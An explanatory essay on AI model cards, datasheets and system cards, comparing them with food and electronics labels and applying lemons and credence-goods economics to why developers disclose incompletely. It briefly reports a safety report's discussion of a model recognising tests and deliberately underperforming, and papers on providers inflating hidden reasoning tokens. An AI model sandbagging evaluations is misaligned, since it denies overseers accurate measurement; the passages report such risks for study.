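# Model cards, datasheets and the economics of product labels: why AI developers disclose incompletely

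## What model cards and datasheets are, and the labels they were modelled on

A model card is a structured document in which the developer of an AI model describes the model's intended uses, test results and limits. A datasheet describes a dataset, the collection of examples that developers use to train or test a model. It explains how the dataset's creators made it, what it contains and what people should use it for. Researchers proposed both formats in 2018. Companies that build the most advanced AI models now publish a much longer document, called a system card, with their major releases. The system card covers tests of the model's abilities and safety, and the safeguards around the model.

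Economists call it information asymmetry when a seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer does. A food company knows how much salt it put in a frozen lasagna, and the shopper does not. Similarly, an AI developer knows which tests its model failed, while the customer sees only the finished service. The people who designed AI documentation looked to trades that had already faced this problem, so much of their vocabulary comes from food packets and electronics catalogues.

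### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended that anyone who releases a trained model attach a record of one to two pages. Most of the group worked at Google, and they presented the idea at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. They complained that users kept finding models' faults first. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

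A single accuracy figure hides that kind of failure, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results by group and by combination of groups. A reader could then look up the results for older women as well as those for women and for older people. They pointed to car safety, where testers started using dummies with female proportions only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

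The proposed card has nine sections. The table lists each section with its entry from the first of two worked examples, a model that detects smiling faces.

| Section | What the developer fills in | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Maker, date, version, type of model, licence | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition |
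| Intended Use | Uses and users in view, and uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, finding smiling photos, describing images to blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may alter performance | Results by gender and age; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but missing |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates with 95% confidence intervals |
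| Evaluation Data | Datasets behind the test results | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training Data | Datasets the model learned from, or a minimum description | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps to reduce them | Faces of public figures only, with no new information about them |
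| Caveats and Recommendations | Whatever concerns remain | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The breakdown showed that the false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the detector missed a larger share of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an application for finding fun moments in a photo album, where catching smiles matters more than correctly ruling them out, but might not suit a diverse audience.

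The second of their two demonstration cards described a toxicity classifier, a model from the Google unit Jigsaw that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. They tested it on artificial sentences, swapping one identity term for another, and printed the results for versions 1 and 5 side by side. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the terms far more evenly. The card did not fully disclose the training data. Its entry opens with the word "Proprietary", followed by a brief description of the sources.

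Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide readership: AI practitioners, other model developers, software engineers building on the model, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, knowledgeable individuals who wanted to adapt it, and people affected by its decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. They made few demands on developers, who could tailor the sections and keep proprietary training techniques to themselves. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" concedes that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and that nobody was likely to standardise cards soon to the degree needed to prevent misleading ones. It looks to other tools, including outside audits, to address that problem.

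### Datasheets, data labels and FactSheets

The datasheet is slightly older than the model card. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), first circulated as a draft in March 2018, borrows the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component, however simple, with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper gives the example of capacitors, which in theory all follow one idealised mathematical model. Real capacitors depart from it in various ways, and which departures matter depends on the circuit. A biased dataset can cause problems throughout a machine learning system, much as a faulty capacitor does in a circuit.

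Gebru and colleagues wrote more than fifty questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some are routine but useful, such as who maintains the dataset and how to contact them. Others could embarrass the creator, such as whether the people in the data consented to its use. As examples, the group completed datasheets for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face recognition dataset, and for a well-known collection of texts for sentiment analysis.

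The International Electrotechnical Commission, which says it draws on close to 20,000 experts, writes standards for how manufacturers make and test electronic components, and a capacitor's datasheet complements those standards. Gebru and colleagues had no such standards for datasets when they adapted the datasheet from electronics, and they stated that they did not intend it to verify or prove what a dataset contains.

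They also tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them among the other questions. After advice from outside lawyers, they dropped the questions that asked directly about compliance with regulations and asked for the underlying facts instead. They warned that a datasheet takes time to write and may expose the dataset's owner to legal risk.

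Two more proposals followed within months. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) copied the typeface and format of the American food panel for a digital label with seven modules, of which only the basic metadata was compulsory. The prototype described a database, compiled by the newsroom ProPublica, of payments from drug and device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals.

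IBM's *FactSheets* paper (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) started from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a written assurance that a product meets a standard. Suppliers often give this assurance voluntarily, based on their own tests. The paper proposed that providers of AI services publish a similar document covering each service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance, voluntarily at first.

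### The Nutrition Facts panel beside the model card

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates Nutrition Facts, the black-and-white panel on packaged food in the United States. According to the FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998), the first rules, in 1973, covered only foods with added nutrients and foods whose makers made a nutritional claim. After Congress passed a new law in 1990, the requirement spread to virtually every food the agency regulates.

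To teach shoppers how to read the panel, the FDA's *How to Understand and Use the Nutrition Facts Label* works through a frozen lasagna. The same lines look like this beside a model card of the 2018 pattern:

| Line on the panel | Frozen lasagna | What fixes its meaning | Nearest entry on a model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving size | 1 cup, four to the package | Federal reference amounts for a customary portion | Test conditions, at the developer's choice |
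| Calories | 280 per serving | One unit of energy for all foods | A headline score, in a metric the developer selects |
| Nutrients to limit | Saturated fat 4.5 g, sodium 850 mg, added sugars 0 g | Weight per serving | Error rates, for groups the developer selects |
| Nutrients to seek | Fibre 4 g, calcium 320 mg, vitamin D 0 mcg | Weight per serving | No agreed list of desirable abilities |
| % Daily Value | Sodium 37% | Share of a daily reference amount, 2,300 mg for sodium | None |
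| Footnote | Explanation of % Daily Value | A diet of 2,000 calories a day | The developer's own account of its metrics |

The FDA advises shoppers to treat 5% of the Daily Value or less as low and 20% or more as high, so someone who doesn't know whether 850 milligrams of sodium is a lot can tell from the percentage column that this lasagna is salty. The smile detector's overall error rates fell between 4% and 14%, but its card gives a newcomer no way to tell whether that is good or bad.

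The sample panel also includes lines that read zero, such as the one for vitamin D, so a shopper can tell that the lasagna contains none. Developers may tailor the sections of a model card, so a missing line there could mean that the result was bad, that the developer didn't test for it, or that the developer considered it irrelevant.

Model cards have sections for intended uses, ethical considerations and caveats, which Nutrition Facts labels lack. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope section on the warning labels on food and toys.

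Federal regulations, reproduced in the government's online code (the eCFR), define the panel's units in detail. A cup is 240 millilitres, a tablespoon is 15, and serving sizes are derived from official tables of what people customarily eat at one sitting. The serving for maraschino cherries is one cherry. Without such rules, a manufacturer could make almost any food look low in calories by choosing a small serving. Arnold and colleagues saw the same danger in AI and argued that someone should codify metrics and testing conditions, because a supplier left to choose might pick the ones that make its service look best. They had no such code to offer, and they doubted that one list of items could suit every industry.

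Nutrition labels are also compulsory. US federal regulations (eCFR) require nutrition information for all food sold for people to eat, apart from listed exemptions, and specify its format. No law required developers to adopt any of the four AI proposals. Arnold and colleagues hoped that customer demand and peer pressure would make FactSheets a de facto requirement, as they believed had happened with Energy Star, the efficiency label on appliances. They warned that compulsory outside checks on immature requirements could stifle a young industry. That worry was reasonable in 2018, when nobody had settled what an AI service should report.

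The last missing piece is the inspector. It is easy to suppose that government laboratories produce the numbers on a food label, but the manufacturer does, and the FDA leaves it free to choose how. What the agency adds is the threat of measuring again. Under the procedure in its 1998 guide, inspectors take one unit from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases, a laboratory analyses the combined sample, and the agency calculates

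laboratory value ÷ label value × 100.

For calories, sugars, fat, cholesterol and sodium, the amount measured in the laboratory must not exceed 120% of the amount on the label. For vitamins, protein and similar nutrients, it must be at least 80% of the labelled amount if they occur naturally in the food and at least 100% if the manufacturer has added them. A product labelled as having 6 grams of fat fails if the laboratory finds 8, which is 133% of the labelled amount. These limits counter the manufacturer's likely temptation to understate fat and overstate vitamins.

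Developers write model cards and datasheets themselves, as manufacturers did with the earlier labels, but no second measurement by someone else is required. Arnold and colleagues thought customers might make that measurement themselves if each metric was defined precisely enough for anyone to reproduce the result. They also noted that American law does not always allow self-declaration and requires makers of children's products to use an accepted laboratory.

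### From two pages to the system card

Developers quickly adopted the name "model card". Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, listed Google, Nvidia and Salesforce among the companies using model cards for some of their public models. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, displayed each model's introductory file under the heading "Model Card" without checking its contents, and what developers wrote in those files fell well short of the proposal.

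The model card format became less adequate as models became more general. A smile detector has one output and a handful of sensible uses, but a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, responds to almost any request, so its developer cannot describe its intended use in two lines. Users also interact with the filters and access rules that the company adds to the model. OpenAI issued documents called system cards with its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and with GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic uses the same name.

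Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September illustrates the change from "model card" to "system card". It covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Fable is open to general users and will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser limits and is available only to vetted people and organisations. A card for the model alone would have left out these differences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed on 9 November.

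Much of the September summary covers topics that the nine sections did not. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and reported that the findings of METR, an outside group that tests AI models, were consistent with this. It raised its rating of alignment risk, roughly the danger that the model's own conduct does catastrophic harm, from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Bias, the main concern of the 2018 card, is now one of the standard safety tests.

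The document has grown but still lacks fixed units like those on the nutrition panel. The weapons thresholds come from Anthropic's own policy, and a reader cannot compare a rating of "low" with another developer's rating the way a shopper can compare the sodium in two lasagnas.

The readership has also shifted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter post, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card two days after the release. The post's headings follow the card's numbering down to subsection 2.3.6, METR's report on the model's capabilities, and it ends with an assessment of the model's own welfare. Mowshowitz has read so many of these documents that he concentrates on what is new. Few of the affected individuals on the 2018 list of readers could read a card this way.

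## What AI developers leave out of their documentation

Incomplete documentation of AI models takes four forms:

1. No document. The developer releases a model and publishes no card for it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, as the magazine Fortune reported.
2. A late document. The card appears after people have started using the model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its report weeks later, according to Dataconomy (2025).
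3. A missing item. The developer publishes documentation but omits a fact that belongs in it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stated in 2024 that it had trained its main model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In 2025 it gave no figure.
4. A result without its evaluation details. The developer publishes a score but omits conditions behind it, such as the test version, the prompts, the number of attempts or the tools the model could use. OpenAI published test scores for its o3 model in 2025 without the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

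The AI21 and o3 examples come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest regular count of what developers publish. A missing item is harder to notice than a missing card, because the reader has to know what the card should contain. Few customers would think to ask which prompts produced a score.

### Missing and late cards

Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model still had no model card. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in 2024. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that the card would follow when the model became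 generally available. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no card either, although it was already generally available. Google had last published a model card more than a year earlier, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro report, when it came, had little detail. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told reporters that it contained too little for anyone to check whether Google was keeping its public safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, another critic quoted by Dataconomy, pointed out that Google had last reported tests for dangerous capabilities in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist, worried that this could leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

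OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Each company used its own criteria to argue that a particular release didn't need a report yet, or at all.

When Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it had never published a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. xAI published its first card some weeks after the release. AI Lab Watch's newsletter post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the card disappointing and said xAI had not replied to the criticism.

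A year later, on 12 August 2026, the company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6. According to Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), this was its second release in a row without a model card. But Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, wrote on 10 September that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with any extensive card. Both accounts can be right if SpaceXAI published the card late, in the four weeks between them.

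### What small developers wrote on Hugging Face

These cases involve some of the most closely watched companies in the world, and they don't show how common missing cards are. The best count of those is old. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111, or 43%, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of the models without cards were rarely downloaded.

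Liang and colleagues then searched the cards by keyword to see which of the usual sections their writers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers readily explained how they had trained a model, but mostly left out how well it worked and where it failed. Even among the 100 most popular models, fewer than half of the cards had an evaluation section. The share of cards with limitations and evaluation sections was also falling over time. Environmental sections were becoming more common, but software had written about 85% of them, because the tool that built the model filled in the carbon figure automatically. Some of these developers might never have disclosed the figure if they had needed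 to add it themselves, which suggests that the effort involved deters disclosure.

The same group ran a trial to find out whether a card attracts users. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and an employee of Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each, of about 600 words. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that they left alone. The cards went up in two batches:

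| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second, week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That is possible, but the larger batch showed no effect and the smaller one had a wide margin of error, from about 11% to 48%. The trial doesn't settle whether a good card attracts users. Writing each card took 40 minutes on average, and running new tests to include in it would take far longer.

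### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many uses, like the ones behind chatbots. Wan and colleagues score the companies that build these models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. A company earns a point for publishing the information, whatever it shows, so a developer that discloses a very large electricity bill gets the same point as one that discloses a small bill.

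The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The 13 companies averaged 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. The table shows each company's total and the percentage of available points it earned in four areas.

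| Company | Total | Properties of training data | Computing power | Risks | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 88% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 0% | 22% | 60% | 88% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| Google | 41 | 0% | 11% | 20% | 88% |
| Amazon | 39 | 0% | 11% | 40% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 63% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | 44% | 20% | 63% |
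| Meta | 31 | 20% | 22% | 20% | 50% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 20% | 11% | 0% | 63% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 50% |

Companies disclose least about the size of their training data, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether any outsider can inspect it. Disclosure averages 15% in this category, followed by 25% for data on how people use the models and 26% for computing power. Only IBM names the sources of data it licensed, and only IBM and Writer give the cost of building a model. By contrast, all 13 companies publish their terms of use and a log of changes. Customers need both, and terms of use also help a company in court.

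The companies also published far more test results about capabilities than about risks. Twelve companies, all except the image company Midjourney, published the results of capability tests. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three showed how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model can answer a question correctly by having memorised it. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that capability results help sell the product, while risk results could be used in a lawsuit against the company.

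#### How much of the fall is real

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two averages measure different things because the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only 9 unchanged. Several indicators became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for almost any description of what its model could do, even one as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

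The companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time, with an average score of 21.5. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official summary, 30% of companies agreed to write a report, down from 74%. This affects the scores because a company writing its own report can publish information that outsiders could not have found.

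Nine companies have scores from both years. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost fewer than 10 points. The nine scores fell by about 6 points on average, roughly a third of the headline fall. Even this comparison is limited, because most of the questions changed and Mistral and Anthropic didn't write their own reports the second time.

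Some developers stopped publishing facts they had once disclosed, which is better evidence that they became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta listed categories of forbidden behaviour for Llama 2 but published neither a similar list nor a technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024. In 2025 it referred instead to its suppliers' sustainability programmes.

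#### The reasons companies give

Some companies now explain why they withhold information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive position. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors work out its methods and could help attackers. It also cited the risk of people planting harmful material in its training data and the lack of a standard way to measure environmental effects.

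IBM disclosed all 34 items about what went into its Granite 3 8B model, so disclosure on this scale is possible. That doesn't prove Google wrong, because IBM put the model's total cost at only about $10 million, and a company with a small model may have fewer secrets worth stealing. Developers reveal the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

How much a company discloses may depend as much on who its customers are as on its wish to protect secrets. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68 on the index, the two that sell mainly to consumers average 22.5, and the seven that do both average about 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them. This evidence is suggestive at most, because only four companies sell mainly to businesses and one of them,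 Amazon, scores 39. One company declined to take part in the index because, it said, such transparency was inappropriate for firms that serve enterprises, yet the three highest scores belong to firms in that group.

### Scores without the conditions behind them

A company gets credit in the index for publishing capability results even if nobody can reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines the results themselves, combining public sources into a database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 102,000 results from both developers and outsiders.

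One example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that figure for MATH-500, one version of the test, so it isn't directly comparable with another model's score on a different version.

For ordinary tests, the group looked for only two settings, the maximum length of the model's answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answer is. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the group also looked for the software around the model and the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results, counting each combination of model, benchmark and measure once. The plan and limits were missing for every agent test in the database.

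In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers gave 0.0% of the basic settings on average and outsiders gave 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues filled the database largely by automatic conversion, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in a footnote may count as missing. The zero is better read as a sign that developers gave no settings where a standard database would pick them up than as proof that they never publish them. A buyer comparing ten models would have much the same difficulty finding the settings.

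For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the group's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings or chance could explain many of these gaps, but nobody can tell which without knowing the settings. The database also does not include results that developers did not publish, such as weaker attempts at a leaderboard.

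Tests for dangerous capabilities vary even more between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what seven developers had reported. On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic described more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 over 16 pages of its system card, with human and AI results for comparison, while DeepSeek reported none for R1.

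Few developers had promised much fuller disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 developers. Their scores for commitments to share evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic scoring highest. Google DeepMind scored 43% and made no commitment to share results with the public. All 12 scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

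### Half a million words

Some developers publish a lot, as Anthropic did with its 16 pages on weapons. Campsie and colleagues, who write the newsletter Free Systems, gathered 22 model and system cards for a September 2026 article, totaling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest.

The newsletter tried to fit each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card, partly to show how difficult this was. Developers often ran different tests. When two cards did report the same benchmark, the developers might have used different versions or tools, given the models different amounts of time to reason, or run only some of the tasks. One card might contain dozens of measured results and another a handful. Campsie and colleagues found relatively little evidence that would let a reader compare two models directly. They add that developers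 often write new tests because the old ones no longer capture the risks they care about, so a new test isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid comparison.

By 30 November, Free Systems' *Model Cards* covered 28 models from nine developers. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 16 of them, so the collection reflects those two developers more than the industry as a whole.

Google's documentation varied widely within 2026. In May, under the heading for known limitations, its card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* only referred the reader to the card for an older model, Gemini 3 Flash. The testing methods were on a separate web page. Google also declined that month to reveal how often the model hallucinates, or invents facts, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google won't say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026). In October, Google, whose 2025 report critics had called too thin,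 published a report so long that few customers would ever read it. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone, including tests by outside groups and a discussion of whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

### Five patterns to explain

Any economic account of disclosure by AI developers has to fit these facts:

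1. Developers report what their models can do far more often than what could go wrong. Twelve of 13 companies published capability results in 2025, and four published risk results at release.
2. They publish scores and omit the conditions, even when stating a condition would take one line.
3. They are most secretive about training data and computing power. This includes companies with excellent models, and some have withdrawn facts that they used to publish.
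4. Companies in the same industry, under much the same laws, behave very differently. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.
5. Some developers voluntarily publish a great deal, including findings that reflect badly on their own models. Anthropic's account of its weapons tests in 2025 is one example. Readers still can't easily compare one developer's documents with another's.

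## Hidden quality: what buyers of a model can and cannot find out

A buyer who can't tell good products from bad ones will pay only what an average product is worth. This price benefits sellers of bad products but hurts sellers of good ones, some of whom may stop selling. Economists have worked with this idea since 1970, and it is the simplest reason to think that gaps in a model card affect people other than its reader.

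### How bad cars drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, suggested that the price of a new car drops sharply once it leaves the showroom because buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad. The usual explanation had been the joy of owning a new car. After some months of driving, an owner knows whether the car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. Buyers don't know, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for a good car, so its owner tends to keep it, and most of the used cars on sale are lemons.

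When cars come in several grades, the market can shrink step by step. Suppose four owners have cars that are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 to them. Each car is worth 25% more to a buyer, so all four should be sold. Buyers know these values but can't tell which car is which, so they offer what the average car on sale is worth to them.

| Round | Cars on offer, by value to the owner | What buyers offer | Who withdraws |
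|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 | $3,125 | Owner of the $4,000 car |
| 2 | $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 | $2,500 | Owner of the $3,000 car |
| 3 | $1,000, $2,000 | $1,875 | Owner of the $2,000 car |
| 4 | $1,000 | $1,250 | Nobody |

Only the worst car sells. Selling all four cars would have created $2,500 of value, and $2,250 of that is lost even though nobody lied or overpaid.

In Akerlof's own example, no cars sell. Their quality, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer every car with a quality below *p*, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. That is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price above 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

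The outcome depends on how much more buyers value the product than sellers do. If the four cars in the table were worth twice as much to buyers as to their owners, buyers would offer $5,000 and every car would sell. The gap is similarly wide for a model that does an hour's work for a few cents, so a market for AI models can flourish even if customers know little about quality.

The owner of a good car can keep driving it if it doesn't sell, but a developer that has trained a good model has already spent the money and gains little by keeping the model off the market. Hidden quality is more likely to do damage earlier, when the developer decides how much to spend on qualities that customers can't see. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. A developer that spent six extra months looking for rare failures would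 improve the reputation of AI models in general, and its competitors would share the benefit.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences as ways markets deal with hidden quality. His example of a chain was the highway restaurant, whose customers are mostly not local and rely on a name they know. A brand name also lets customers retaliate if a product disappoints them, by no longer buying it. The large AI developers all have names to protect, but customers can only retaliate if they eventually find out that a product was bad.

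### Looking, using and trusting

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished in 1970 between search goods and experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before they pay. They can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after consuming them.

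Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011) that economists use "credence good" in two senses. In the first, customers can tell whether the product worked but not whether it was the right one to buy. Someone whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed all those new parts. In the second, customers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food or electricity from clean sources. *Contesting fake news* (2025) calls these "label credence goods". Most of what is missing from AI documentation is closer to this second kind.

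One product usually has attributes of all three types. Katyal and Kesari (2020), in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, quote the legal scholar Ariel Katz's example of a can of tuna. A shopper can see that it looks like a can of tuna, and can learn by eating it whether the contents taste like tuna. Whether they really are tuna, and whether they are safe, the shopper has to take on trust. AI models divide up in much the same way:

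| Attribute of a model | Type | How a customer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token, speed | Search | Price list and a short trial |
| Quality of answers on the customer's own task | Experience | Regular use, with someone checking the answers |
| Rare failures | Credence for most customers | Checking many thousands of answers |
| Where the training data came from | Credence | No reliable way from the answers alone |
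| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a weapon | Credence | Tests designed and judged by specialists |

Training data is much like a food's country of origin, which USDA's *Food Labeling* gives as an example of a credence attribute because consumers can't see, feel or experience it. A model may occasionally repeat a passage that someone recognises, which reveals one source, but buyers can't work out the full list from its answers. Dangerous capabilities stay hidden because ordinary customers never ask for help making a nerve agent, and the harm from such help would fall mostly on people who aren't customers.

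This sorting fits some of the omissions recorded in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Nearly all the companies published results on capabilities, which customers will partly discover for themselves. They disclosed least about training data, where customers would rarely notice poor quality. Developers also disclose little about computing power, but that fits less well, because most customers have no reason to treat it as a measure of quality. The sorting also doesn't explain why a developer with carefully sourced data wouldn't disclose that.

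Experiments suggest that reputation improves markets for credence goods less than markets for experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues report that Huck, Lünser and Tyran found a market for experience goods worked better when sellers could build a reputation. Dulleck and colleagues then ran a credence goods market with 936 participants, in which the seller knew what the customer needed and the customer didn't. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for supplying something good enough. These customers could at least see whether their problem had been solved, but customers who wonder about a model's training data have no comparable way to check.

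### Where the categories blur

Developers publish their price per token, but a customer's bill also depends on the number of tokens, which can be hard to check. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers typically charge for this text but hide it. According to *CoIn* (2025), the hidden tokens often make up most of the cost, and customers cannot verify them. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could add fabricated tokens, or slip in an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can", which could lead the model to produce unnecessary reasoning. Publishing the reasoning would help customers detect fabricated tokens, but it wouldn't show them whether the extra steps were necessary. Both papers describe what providers could do and are not evidence that any particular provider does it.

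A large customer can move some attributes up the table. A bank can test a model on thousands of its old cases before signing a contract, which turns performance on its own task into a search attribute. Rare failures are harder to detect. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 uses, a bank that tests it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it needs about 30,000 tests, and somebody has to check all the answers. Once the bank sends the model a million requests a month, it will encounter about 100 of these mistakes a month, so it can learn about them from experience. A small firm making 50 requests a day would wait more than six months, on average, for its first.

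The bank has little reason to publish what it learns, so the small firm gains nothing from the bank's tests. The bank cannot find out by testing where the training data came from, so it has to ask the developer and perhaps insist on a guarantee in the contract. Such requests may help to explain the high index scores of developers that sell mainly to businesses, though customers who can test a model themselves also have less need of a card.

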